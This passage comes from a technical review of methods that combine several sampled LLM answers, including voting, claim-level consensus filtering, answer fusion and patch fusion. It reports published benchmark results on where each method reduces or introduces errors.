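Wrong answers varied much more in mathematics than on multiple-choice questions. The limited number of options explains only part of the difference, since two wrong answers picked at random from ten options would match just 11% of the time.

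Scattering explains only part of the benefit. On questions where fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote found the correct answer only 14.4% of the time for models without reasoning and 9.8% for models with it. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from questions that a model usually gets right, where voting removes occasional mistakes whether or not they are scattered. This would also explain PaLM's gains on yes-or-no questions, which have only one possible wrong answer.

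Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match each other in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. But it also reduced the average share of questions that most samples got wrong, from 36.9% to 13.6%.

A verifier can help when the correct answer is among the sampled answers but loses the vote. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, a perfect verifier would have raised accuracy from 78.4% to 87.7%. They tried an imperfect one, in which the model wrote eight programs to solve each problem. If at least six programs produced the same answer, that answer replaced the voted answer when the two differed. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Under the same rule, eight additional written solutions from the same model rarely changed the voted answer.

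Weighting votes by the model's confidence does not replace such a check. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Errors that survive the vote

Different models often make the same mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when more than one model missed a question from the MATH benchmark, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Two models would rarely give the same wrong number by chance, although mistakes in the benchmark's answer key could explain some of the overlap.

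In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs gave the same answer to 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of the excess must come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which would attract even unrelated models. But models from the same developer shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

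Shared errors also distort oversight data. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because the grader marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

Models may be less likely to share the errors they make most consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives in its most likely response and in all of 15 further samples. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60% from the leaderboard, because it includes questions that the second model answered correctly and counts a match only if the second model repeats the error in every sample.

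Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Qwen and Llama families. Compared with smaller models, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of disagreement between samples, worked well only on errors that varied. A randomly chosen error of this kind had higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct answer 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. For self-consistent errors, the range was 36% to 54%, roughly what guessing would give. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect errors from Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity, and it ranked a self-consistent error on science questions as more suspect than a correct answer 79% of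 the time. Adding a second model's internal activity as it read the same answer raised this to 87%.

### Errors that depend on the prompt

The samples in a pool usually share one prompt, which can make an unstable answer look stable. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 older open models on eight benchmarks, mostly by changing the order of the answer options or of the examples in the prompt. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat's overall accuracy stayed close to 35%, but its answer changed at least once on about 60% of the questions. Several other models changed their answers on more than half.

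On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the largest model in each family changed its answer on only 17% to 23% of the questions, and most errors persisted. These shares depend on how many versions of a prompt the researchers tried, because a question counts as changed if even one answer differs. The study covers only multiple-choice questions.

Voting over versions of a prompt that list the options in different orders could scatter errors caused by option order across different answers. Ding's results suggest that this would matter on GPQA Diamond, where part of the agreement between samples came from an option's position rather than its content. Such a vote would not remove a common misconception. Varying the prompt also helped less than sampling in Wang and colleagues' experiments with an older model, LaMDA. Voting over 40 orderings of the worked examples raised its accuracy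 on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 samples from a single prompt raised it to 27.7%.

### Correct answers that do not match

Voting also requires a way to recognise that two answers are the same. Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with *GRACE*, a system in which several AI agents write and run code to answer a question about a data table. Across 263 pools of up to four candidate results, voting chose a correct result 63.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for a random pick.

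An average pool contained 3.7 usable results, of which 2.3 were correct, so repeated errors were not the main cause. But the results were small tables, and the vote treated two as equal only if their format and contents matched. In 63.9% of the pools, no two results matched, so the vote had no agreement to count.

GRACE's selector uses a language model to compare the candidates and either accept one or reject the whole pool. It chose a correct result 66.9% of the time, while a perfect selector would have reached 77.6%. When a pool contained a correct result, the selector usually found it. When every result was wrong, it rejected the pool in only 10.2% of cases and accepted a wrong result in the rest. A plain vote always returns an answer, so it would have rejected none of these pools. All the candidates came from code that had run without errors, which did not show that the code had answered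 the right question.

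## Keeping only the claims that several answers share

Two long answers to the same question almost never match, so an ordinary vote can't pick a winner. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, instead put eight answers into one prompt and told the model that had written them to pick the one most consistent with the others. Compared with picking an answer at random, this raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, from 62.9% to 67.7% with Google's PaLM 2-L and from 80.6% to 82.5% with GPT-3.5.

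The method returns a whole answer, so any errors scattered through that answer remain. The model may also fail to compare the answers at all. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, and Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, both found that the model often returned whichever answer came first in the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues applied the method to document-length answers from six small open models, claim precision fell for all six, by 0.1 to 2.1 points.

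Other methods count agreement on smaller pieces of text and build a new answer from the pieces that enough samples share.

### Clustering sentences

Atomic Self-Consistency, the method of Thirukovalluru and colleagues, starts with 50 answers to one question and splits them into sentences. A small model converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program groups sentences whose numbers are close. The method uses the size of each group as a measure of agreement and discards groups below a threshold. It then takes the longest sentence from each remaining group and asks the original model to merge these sentences into one answer. If the question asks for a list, the method treats each item as a unit and returns the remaining items without rewriting them.

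The list questions give the clearest results because they are scored on both precision and recall. These are the figures for ChatGPT on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many correct answers.

| Method | Items per list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| Single answer, minus items with low agreement | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% |
| Atomic Self-Consistency | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% |
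| Random items from all 50 answers | 7.1 | 22.2% | 13.8% |
| Random groups, whatever their size | 7.1 | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Groups that a retrieved passage supports | 40.8 | 13.4% | 29.8% |

Atomic Self-Consistency raised recall by about half but precision by only 1.6 points. Because the lists also became longer, the average number of wrong items per list rose from 4.1 to about 5.5. A user who wants fewer wrong items would do better with the second method, which starts with one answer and uses the other 49 only to remove items from it.

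The two random methods performed as probability theory predicts. Drawing items at random favours those with a high agreement count, and precision stayed close to that of a single answer. Drawing groups at random, regardless of size, removed that advantage and cut precision almost in half.

The last row shows that a verifier has to be strict to be useful. The verifier in that row accepted an item if a language model judged that any one of five Wikipedia passages supported it, and the lists grew to about 41 items, most of them wrong. But the agreement threshold missed many correct items. Keeping every correct item in the 50 answers would have given a recall of 40.1%, nearly twice what the method achieved.

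On questions that call for prose, Thirukovalluru and colleagues measured recall but not precision. ChatGPT's combined answers to ambiguous questions included 44.1% of the expected short answers, compared with 37.1% for a single answer, and its combined answers to "how" and "why" questions from Reddit covered 21.4% of the reference claims, compared with 18.7%. The combined answers were also about 80% and 57% longer, respectively, so they may have contained more unsupported claims.

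The instructions for merging make this more likely because they tell the model to "add any missing details" and include sample answers that do so. In one example, the input is seven sentences about the novel *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, and the sample answer gives the father's name as Ralf, which is in none of them. The last step can therefore add claims with an agreement count of zero after the filter has run.

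### Scoring claims in a graph

*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) works with single claims because a sentence can mix true and false ones. Its method, uncertainty-aware decoding, has a model list the claims in five answers and merge those with the same meaning. The model then checks every claim against every answer, producing a graph that links each claim to the answers that contain it. The method scores the claims, discards those below a threshold and has the model write a text from the rest.

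A claim's agreement count is the number of links it has in the graph. Jiang and colleagues prefer a score called closeness, which is the number of other points in the graph divided by the sum of their distances from the claim. The distance between two points is the number of links on the shortest path between them. A claim scores well if many answers contain it, or if the few answers that contain it share many claims with the other answers.

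The five Einstein answers and their ten claims form a graph of 15 points. A claim's closeness is the number of other points, 14, divided by the sum of its distances to them. The distances from "won the prize for the photoelectric effect" add up to 27, so its closeness is 14/27, or 0.52. The false claim that he failed mathematics has the highest closeness of the ten, at 14/25, or 0.56. Closeness separates some claims that appear in the same number of answers, but the true claim about the presidency of Israel and the false one about a third marriage both score 0.36 because they appear in the same answer.

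Jiang and colleagues tested both scores on biographies, using ten GPT-4 answers for each. A randomly chosen true claim outscored a randomly chosen false one 85.5% of the time by closeness and 83.9% of the time by agreement count, compared with 70.1% when GPT-4 was asked how confident it was in each claim. The advantage of closeness over counting was larger for older models but has since almost vanished. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. The best graph score was never more than one point ahead of a simple measure of agreement. They also found little benefit from more than five samples.

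Agreement separated true claims from false ones less well outside biographies. For the five models, it ranked a true claim above a false one 72% to 79% of the time on biographies, but 67% to 72% of the time on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Bouchard and colleagues chose the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, so less familiar topics could well be harder.

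They also tried turning each claim into a question and checking whether the model answered it consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues had done with larger units of text. This worked much less well. A question such as "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers (comedian, writer and actress), so a model can vary its answer without making a mistake.

Removing the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims with the least agreement raised precision from 72% to about 90%. Of every 100 claims, the filter removed about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the edited text sounds more certain than the original because readers no longer see the doubtful claims, so their software also shows the original answer and a score for every claim. Someone using a filtered report to check an AI system would need the same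 information, because a point the samples disagreed on may be the one most worth investigating.

### Pooling predictions one token at a time

Integrative Decoding combines sampled answers while generating a new one, without splitting them into pieces or counting anything. Cheng and colleagues first sample up to 16 answers. They then build one prompt per sample, containing the question, that sample, and the question again with an instruction to answer it once more. The model processes these prompts in parallel. At each step, the software adds up each possible next token's log-probabilities across the prompts and chooses the token with the highest total. It appends that token to every prompt, so they all continue the same new answer.

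Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so it does not always select the answer that ranks highest under most prompts. Suppose two prompts give "violin" 60% and "cello" 30%, while a third, whose sample mentions a cello, gives "violin" 5% and "cello" 90%. The products are 0.018 for "violin" and 0.081 for "cello", so the third prompt outweighs the other two.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on six open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They report gains of 11.2, 15.4 and 8.5 points on three benchmarks, but each figure is the largest gain among the six models.

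| Benchmark | Measure | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness multiplied by informativeness | 3.7 (Mistral) | 11.2 (Llama 3) |
| Biographies | Share of correct achievements, five requested per computer scientist | 1.1 (Llama 2) | 15.4 (Llama 3) |
| LongFact | Precision and recall combined, in document-length answers | 1.6 (Llama 2) | 8.5 (Gemma 2) |

Even after the largest gain on Biographies, only 42% of the achievements that Llama 3 listed were correct. On LongFact, most of the improvement came from recall, which rose by 1.9 to 11.4 points, while precision rose by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The method produced answers with more true claims and a slightly lower share of false ones. In tests on Biographies with five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 3.3 to 10.5 points.

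Three of the competing methods asked a model to write a new answer using the samples or facts extracted from them. On LongFact, recall fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of these methods and models, usually by more than ten points. The comparison with Integrative Decoding is not entirely fair, because it used 16 samples and two of the three rewriting methods used only four, to keep their prompts from becoming too long.

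### Aligning the answers

Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, rely on the fact that answers from one model tend to have similar wording. Their method, ConGrs ("consensus graphs"), lines up five answers word by word with an algorithm that biologists use to compare proteins. Between the passages that all five share, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, groups the differing passages that mean the same thing. The method keeps each passage that appears in a large enough share of the answers, joins the passages in order, and has GPT-4.1 mini repair the grammar. If only fragments remain, GPT-4.1 mini declines to answer.

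Ghosh and colleagues used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, which with five answers mean that a claim must appear in at least two or at least three of them, respectively. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-72B's biographies of 100 people. The claim counts appear to cover only the people for whom a method gave an answer.

| Method | True claims | False claims | Average precision | People answered |
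|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sample | 19.2 | 8.5 | 68.1% | 97% |
| Shortest sample | 19.0 | 8.1 | 68.9% | 95% |
| Sample most similar to the others | 19.5 | 8.0 | 69.6% | 96% |
| Consensus written by a model | 20.9 | 9.0 | 69.3% | 97% |
| Atomic Self-Consistency, 2 of 5 | 18.8 | 6.1 | 68.8% | 97% |
| Atomic Self-Consistency, 3 of 5 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 73.3% | 88% |
| ConGrs, 2 of 5 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 71.5% | 92% |
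| ConGrs, 3 of 5 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 79.5% | 85% |

Selecting one of the samples made little difference, and the model-written consensus added both true and false claims. Only the methods with a threshold removed many false claims. With the threshold at three of five samples, ConGrs and Atomic Self-Consistency left equally few false claims, but ConGrs kept 4.6 more true claims per answer. This is probably because Atomic Self-Consistency keeps or drops whole sentences, so it loses true claims that share a sentence with false ones.

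Part of ConGrs's gain in precision comes from declining to answer. The original samples averaged only 31% precision for the people it declined to describe at the lower threshold. Leaving those people out would by itself raise average precision from 68% to about 71%, which is nearly the whole gain at that threshold. But the fall in false claims from 8.5 to 6.0 per answer is too large for refusals alone to explain.

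Filtering removed more of Llama-3.3-70B's answers. The average share of people it answered for fell from 59% before filtering to 43% at the higher threshold, while false claims per answer fell from 6.5 to 1.8.

In a smaller test on 25 people, ConGrs gave 19.0 true and 8.6 false claims per answer. Uncertainty-aware decoding gave 27.3 true and 20.8 false, which is 8.3 more true claims but 12.2 more false ones. Ghosh and colleagues reported only one setting for each method, and a stricter threshold would have removed some of the false claims from uncertainty-aware decoding. ConGrs still needed much less computation, since its second model processed 82% fewer tokens.

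The last step of ConGrs, a grammar repair, could add false claims, as in Atomic Self-Consistency, but it seldom did. In a manual check of 100 biographies, it wrongly dropped five claims, changed two and added two, which is far too few additions to affect precision.

ConGrs and Atomic Self-Consistency can both keep a claim that appears in only one answer if it is part of a longer passage. ConGrs instructs GPT-4.1 mini to treat a passage as equivalent to one that contains the same information and more, and then keeps the longest version. If two answers say that Einstein played the violin and a third says that he played the violin and the cello, ConGrs could count all three as agreeing and keep the claim about the cello. Atomic Self-Consistency has a similar problem because it takes the longest sentence from each group.

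### Questions with a false premise

A model should decline to answer some prompts, such as "Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize?", since he accepted it. Ghosh and colleagues used two tasks of this kind from HALoGEN, a confabulation benchmark. One consists of questions with a false premise, and the other of requests for scientific references that support a false claim. They sampled five answers to each of 250 prompts per task, then compared ConGrs with a consensus written by another model, GPT-4o mini, which was told to combine what the five answers agreed on and to abstain if they were too different.

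The table shows the hallucination score, the rate at which a method gives a fabricated answer. ConGrs uses the three-of-five threshold.

| Model that wrote the samples | False premise: average sample | Written consensus | ConGrs | References: average sample | Written consensus | ConGrs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
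| OLMo-2-32B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

On false premises, the written consensus scored higher than the average sample for five of the six models and the same for OLMo-2-32B, which almost never fell for a false premise. ConGrs lowered the score for all six, using the same samples. This is some of the clearest evidence that the same samples can yield more or less confabulation depending on how they are combined.

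The written consensus did worse because it refused less often. OLMo-2-7B's samples answered 51% of the false-premise questions, but the consensus answered 76%. GPT-4o mini may have treated refusals as answers with no content and written the consensus from the samples that made claims. Results were similar on a third HALoGEN task, which asks about meetings that never took place between historical figures. OLMo-2-32B was the only model whose samples often invented details, in 25% of cases. That rate rose to 31% with a written consensus and fell to 6% with ConGrs.

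On the reference task, the written consensus helped five of the six models and left the sixth unchanged. It even beat ConGrs for the two smallest Llama and OLMo models. Invented references probably differ from one sample to the next, so GPT-4o mini could detect that the texts were too different and abstain as instructed. It gets no such signal when all five answers accept the same false premise.

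The two procedures also use different models and instructions. The grammar-repair prompt in ConGrs calls for abstaining if the text expresses a lack of knowledge, while the consensus prompt calls for it only if the texts are too different. A better consensus prompt might therefore have closed some of the gap on false premises.

ConGrs answered fewer false-premise questions than Qwen2.5-72B's individual samples did, but its answers weren't much more reliable. The samples answered 25% of the questions and ConGrs answered 11%, and about two-thirds of the answers were fabricated in both cases. Changing the model could help even more than filtering, but not on every task. A single answer from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 0.01 on false premises but 0.74 on references (lower is better).

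### Choosing the threshold

Ghosh and colleagues also ran ConGrs on pools of ten answers for 25 people, with thresholds from 0.1, which keeps everything, to 0.7. The results below are for Qwen2.5-72B at a temperature of 0.9. The share of true claims is the second column divided by the sum of the second and third columns.

| Minimum number of answers | True claims | False claims | Share true | People answered |
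|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 20.8 | 30.4 | 41% | 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 54% | 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 13.9 | 4.8 | 74% | 84% |
| 4 of 10 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 80% | 84% |
| 5 of 10 | 11.9 | 2.2 | 84% | 80% |
| 7 of 10 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 85% | 76% |

Most of the benefit comes from removing claims that only one or two answers contain, as in the earlier worked example. Raising the threshold from five to seven removed 19% of the true claims and 21% of the false ones, so precision hardly changed. At a temperature of 0.7, however, the same increase raised precision from 80% to 86%. The test included only 25 people, which is too few to determine exactly where the gains end.

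The best threshold also depends on the subject. Ghosh and colleagues found that keeping every claim added many true claims and almost no false ones for people whose Wikipedia pages attract many readers, while a high threshold worked better for obscure people. Using one threshold for all prompts will therefore remove too many claims from some answers and too few from others.

The number of candidate claims also matters. Jiang and colleagues compared filtering the claims of one answer with filtering the claims of all five. Filtering all five gave more true claims when they wanted a long answer, but filtering one reached a higher maximum precision. The QAMPARI lists showed the same trade-off.

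### Errors that most of the answers contain

Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which no threshold would work. Qwen2.5-72B wrote five biographies of Roman Pavlyuchenko, a Russian footballer, with five different dates of birth, all wrong, which a filter easily removes. But four of the biographies say he started his career in Spartak Moscow's youth system, which is false, while only three say he moved to Tottenham Hotspur in 2008, which is true. Any threshold low enough to keep the year of the transfer also keeps the false youth career. Two biographies give his birthplace as Moscow and two as Togliatti, so a threshold of two could keep both.

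The published tests of these methods took each pool of answers from a single model. Adding other models might help, since Tan and colleagues found that one model's most consistent errors often differ from another's. But ConGrs might then have trouble aligning the answers, because it depends on shared wording. Its five biographies from one model shared an average of seven passages, each about eight words long.

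The heavy use of biographies probably makes the methods look better than they are. A biography contains many dates, places and titles that a model can invent differently each time, and each one can usually stand alone. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that claims in other texts may depend on each other. A step in a mathematical solution may make no sense without the one before it, so Ghosh and colleagues used the differences between solutions only to locate possible errors. The model then checked those places and wrote a new solution. On a set of competition problems, this method was right 65% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 59% for voting. When it failed even though the pool contained a correct solution, it was because the model had wrongly rejected every correct one.

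Biographies also score higher when they include uninformative claims. Amatya and colleagues found filler in 36% to 46% of the biographies from nearly every method they tested, and leaving out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points for the methods that produce long biographies. Agreement filters may make this problem worse, since a bland sentence such as "she made important contributions to her field" is likely to appear in most samples. Gains of one or two points are also hard to interpret because the scoring varies. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the automatic scorer extracted the same claims both times from fewer than half of them.

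## Letting a model write one answer from several

A model that writes a new answer from several others has more freedom than a filter, which can help or hurt. Some systems prompt a model to do this, and others train one for it.

### Fusing answers with a prompt

Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, tested a simple version called Fusion-of-N. A model receives the user's request and, typically, five answers in random order. Its instructions are to compare the answers' strengths and weaknesses, then write a new answer that combines the best parts and avoids the weak ones. The instructions also call for accurate information, but they don't mention agreement between the answers, and the prompt includes no source for checking them.

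For comparison, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) selected the highest-scoring of the same five answers. On open-ended prompts in 11 languages, GPT-4o judged whether each method's output was better than an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, both wrote and fused the five answers, fusion's win rate against Gemini was on average 3.8 percentage points higher than selection's. When the much smaller Aya Expanse 8B wrote the answers and Command A fused them, the difference was 8.0 points. Some of that larger gain may come from a stronger model writing the final text.

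Fusion scored higher than selection on translation in all ten languages tested. In German, Russian and Chinese, it scored slightly higher than the best of the five translations, which no selection method can do.

Khairi and colleagues also used fusion to make training data. Five models from different developers answered the same prompts, and one of the five, Command A, fused their answers. The researchers then fine-tuned a 111-billion-parameter model on either the fused answers or the ones the reward model selected.

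| Test after fine-tuning | What the score measures | Selected data | Fused data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended prompts | How often GPT-4o preferred the answer to Gemini 2.5 Flash's | 43.8% | 46.3% |
| Translation | Quality according to an automatic metric | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| GeoFactX, written reasoning | GPT-4o's rating | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| GeoFactX, final answer | Match with the known answer | 52.4% | 54.2% |
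| School mathematics | Match with the known answer | 90.5% | 89.2% |

GeoFactX is a set of geography questions in five languages. The overall gain in correct answers is 1.8 points, but results by language range from a loss of 1.6 points in Hindi to a gain of 4.4 in Swahili. A chart in the same paper gives an overall gain of only 1.0 points. In English, fine-tuning on either kind of data lowered the model's accuracy below its original 75.2%. Fusion also did not help a smaller model with 7 billion parameters on open-ended prompts. In direct comparisons in all 11 languages, GPT-4o preferred the version trained on selected answers.

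The training answers themselves differed more. On the GeoFactX training questions, 58.6% of the fused answers were correct, compared with 49.8% of the selected ones. The most accurate of the five models reached 48.9%. Command A reached only 40.5% by itself, so it answered much more accurately after reading the others. This may be partly because it could see which answer most of them gave. Khairi and colleagues did not compare fusion with a plain vote, which would have used the same information.

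Only the geography and mathematics scores are based on known correct answers, and they cover only the final answer. None of the tests counts unsupported claims in the text. The results on open-ended prompts measure GPT-4o's preferences, and it could prefer a fused answer because it covers more points. Chen and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning models and found that a judge can prefer the answers with lower claim precision.

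### Fusing a model's own answers

*LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests generative self-aggregation, in which a single model writes three answers, reads them and writes a fourth. The paper compares this method with a vote over four answers and with asking the same model to pick one of three.

| GPT-4o mini | One answer | Model picks one | Vote | Self-aggregation |
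|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 76.5% | 76.8% | 77.3% | 78.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.1% | 38.4% | 40.4% | 42.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 80.9% | 80.5% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 73.2% | 72.6% | – | 74.2% |
| AlpacaEval (judged preference) | 48.0% | 50.2% | – | 55.9% |

On questions with a fixed answer, self-aggregation did about as well as voting or slightly better. Its largest gain was again in a judge's preference. With GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, it beat picking one answer in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test and tied in the other. Li, Feng and colleagues suggest that ordinary training prepares models better for writing answers than for judging them.

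A synthesising model can also write a correct answer when most of the answers it is given are wrong. In one example, two of Llama's three solutions to a word problem about wolves and cougars were wrong. The synthesising model wrote a correct fourth solution, using a more direct method than the correct one it was given.

### Training a model to combine answers

Small models often do badly at this task without training. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, gave models five solutions to each math problem and asked for one final answer. They then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of problems.

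| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution | 45.5% |
| Vote over five | 49.7% |
| Untrained 3B model reads all five | 28.7% |
| Untrained 7B model reads all five | 43.8% |
| Trained 3B model reads all five | 56.1% |
| At least one of the five is correct | 59.7% |

The untrained models did worse than a single solution, even though they had five to work from. The trained model's accuracy was within four points of the share of problems for which the pool contained a correct solution. In *The Majority is not always right* (2025), a trained model with 1.7 billion parameters similarly beat both voting and its own untrained version by three to seven points on four sets of contest problems. Its training data included problems on which the most common answer was wrong, so it had to learn when to reject the majority.

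These rewards require questions with known answers, and they do not penalise false statements made before a correct final answer. The skill may also be specific to mathematics. When Qi and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA without further training, they found very little gain over voting. The misconceptions in that benchmark are repeated errors, and a model that has learned to spot faulty calculations may not recognise them.

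Training can improve selection too. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to pick the best of eight solutions. On one set of contest problems, its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 36.3%, compared with 25.0% for a vote. On two others, it gained about 16 points but finished less than two points ahead of the vote. They chose selection partly because, they report, Qi and colleagues had found that synthesised answers often just copy one of the inputs. If so, much of the gain from trained synthesis may come from choosing a good solution rather than combining parts of several.

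### When writing loses to choosing

Software repair allows a direct comparison between writing a new answer and choosing an existing one, because tests can show whether a patch fixes the bug. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected patches from six coding systems for each of 500 real bugs. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro either to select one patch or to write a new one using the collected patches.

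| Method | Bugs fixed, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Random patch from the pool | 388 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro selects a patch | 396 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes a fused patch | 317 |
| Fixed rules combine repeated edits | 426 |
| At least one patch in the pool is correct | 443 |

Writing a fused patch fixed 79 fewer bugs than selecting one. Part of the loss was a matter of format, since 96 of the fused patches were malformed and the software could not apply them. But the model also replaced correct work with its own. It failed on 126 of the 443 bugs for which the pool held a correct patch, and in 92 of those cases it had written a new patch that did not work. (Some of the 92 must have been malformed, because the two groups are too large not to overlap.)

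In theory, the main advantage of synthesis is that it can produce a correct answer when every candidate is wrong, but that never happened here. The fused patches fixed 317 bugs, all of them among the 443 that at least one patch in the pool already fixed. On a second set of 300 bugs in several programming languages, selection fixed 214 and fusion fixed 183, and fusion again fixed none that every candidate had missed.

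The fixed rules did produce a correct patch from failed ones. Yang and colleagues' program, PatchFusion, groups similar patches, picks a representative one, and keeps edits that at least two patches share. In one bug in the web framework Django, a command launched with an empty set of environment variables. All six patches failed. Three corrected the function that returned the variables, and the other three corrected the call that used them. PatchFusion combined the two corrections and fixed the bug.

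PatchFusion rarely built a working patch that was not already in the pool, doing so eight times across the two sets of bugs. Most of its advantage came from choosing a good patch, which by itself fixed 421 bugs. Combining edits raised the total to 426. The researchers observed no case where combining edits broke a working patch.

### Dropping true items and admitting false ones

*Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Shamay, 2026) describes the opposite problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 searched batches of workplace messages for relevant items five times and then merged the five lists. On a scale from 0 to 1, the merged list's recall was 0.073 lower than that of the union of the five lists, because the model sometimes dropped true items that only one search had found. The merged list's recall was also 0.048 lower than that of a single list the model had picked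 as the best.

The union was almost certain to have the highest recall, because a method that only removes items from a pool can't have higher recall than keeping all of them. How much recall merging lost is more informative, and it depended on the instructions. With a prompt that emphasised finding everything, the merged list's recall came within 0.002 of the union's. The study is small, covering one model and one person's messages from a single week. It also doesn't report precision, so it can't show how many irrelevant items the union kept.

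BioASQ, a yearly competition in answering biomedical questions, provides both measures. In *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) combined lists from three systems with a fixed rule that merges items sharing a synonym, ranks them by votes, and stops at 12 items. These are the results on 83 questions that ask for a list.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 (precision and recall combined) |
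|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 62.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 64.4% | 65.2% |
| Union of the three | 65.3% | 65.3% | 61.9% |

Compared with GPT-5.5 alone, the union raised recall by only 0.9 points and lowered precision by 5.4. The lists probably overlapped a good deal, since in a separate sample of 20 questions the union contained 183 items and GPT-5.5's own lists contained 178. Items that only one system proposed were sometimes wrong, which is why the union scored below one of the team's other methods in a later round of the competition.

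A small example from the paper shows why the choice is difficult. The correct list is A and C. One system answers A and B, and the other answers B and C. Either answer alone contains one correct item and B, while the union contains both correct items and B. A filter that requires two votes would return only B, which is wrong.

The failures in these three studies have different causes. In program repair, the model invented content that no candidate contained. In the message search, the model dropped too many items that appeared in only one answer. The BioASQ rule kept too many such items. Changing how strongly an aggregator favours agreement can help with the last two problems but not with invention. One way to limit invention is to require every part of the output to come from an answer in the pool, as PatchFusion does.

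Whether to keep an item that appears only once depends on how often such items are true. In the earlier worked example only 4% were true, because the model could invent a different false claim each time. The share is probably higher in a search through supplied messages, since each item refers to a real message that someone can open and check. Dropping a rare but true item may also do more harm than keeping a false one, for instance when several reviewers list possible faults in an AI system and a person will check each one.

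### True claims that form a false whole

A synthesis that contains only true claims can still mislead. The example of the two men called Dick Hanley comes from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, which tested models on 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. For each name, the models wrote one biography from five retrieved passages, which were often about different people.

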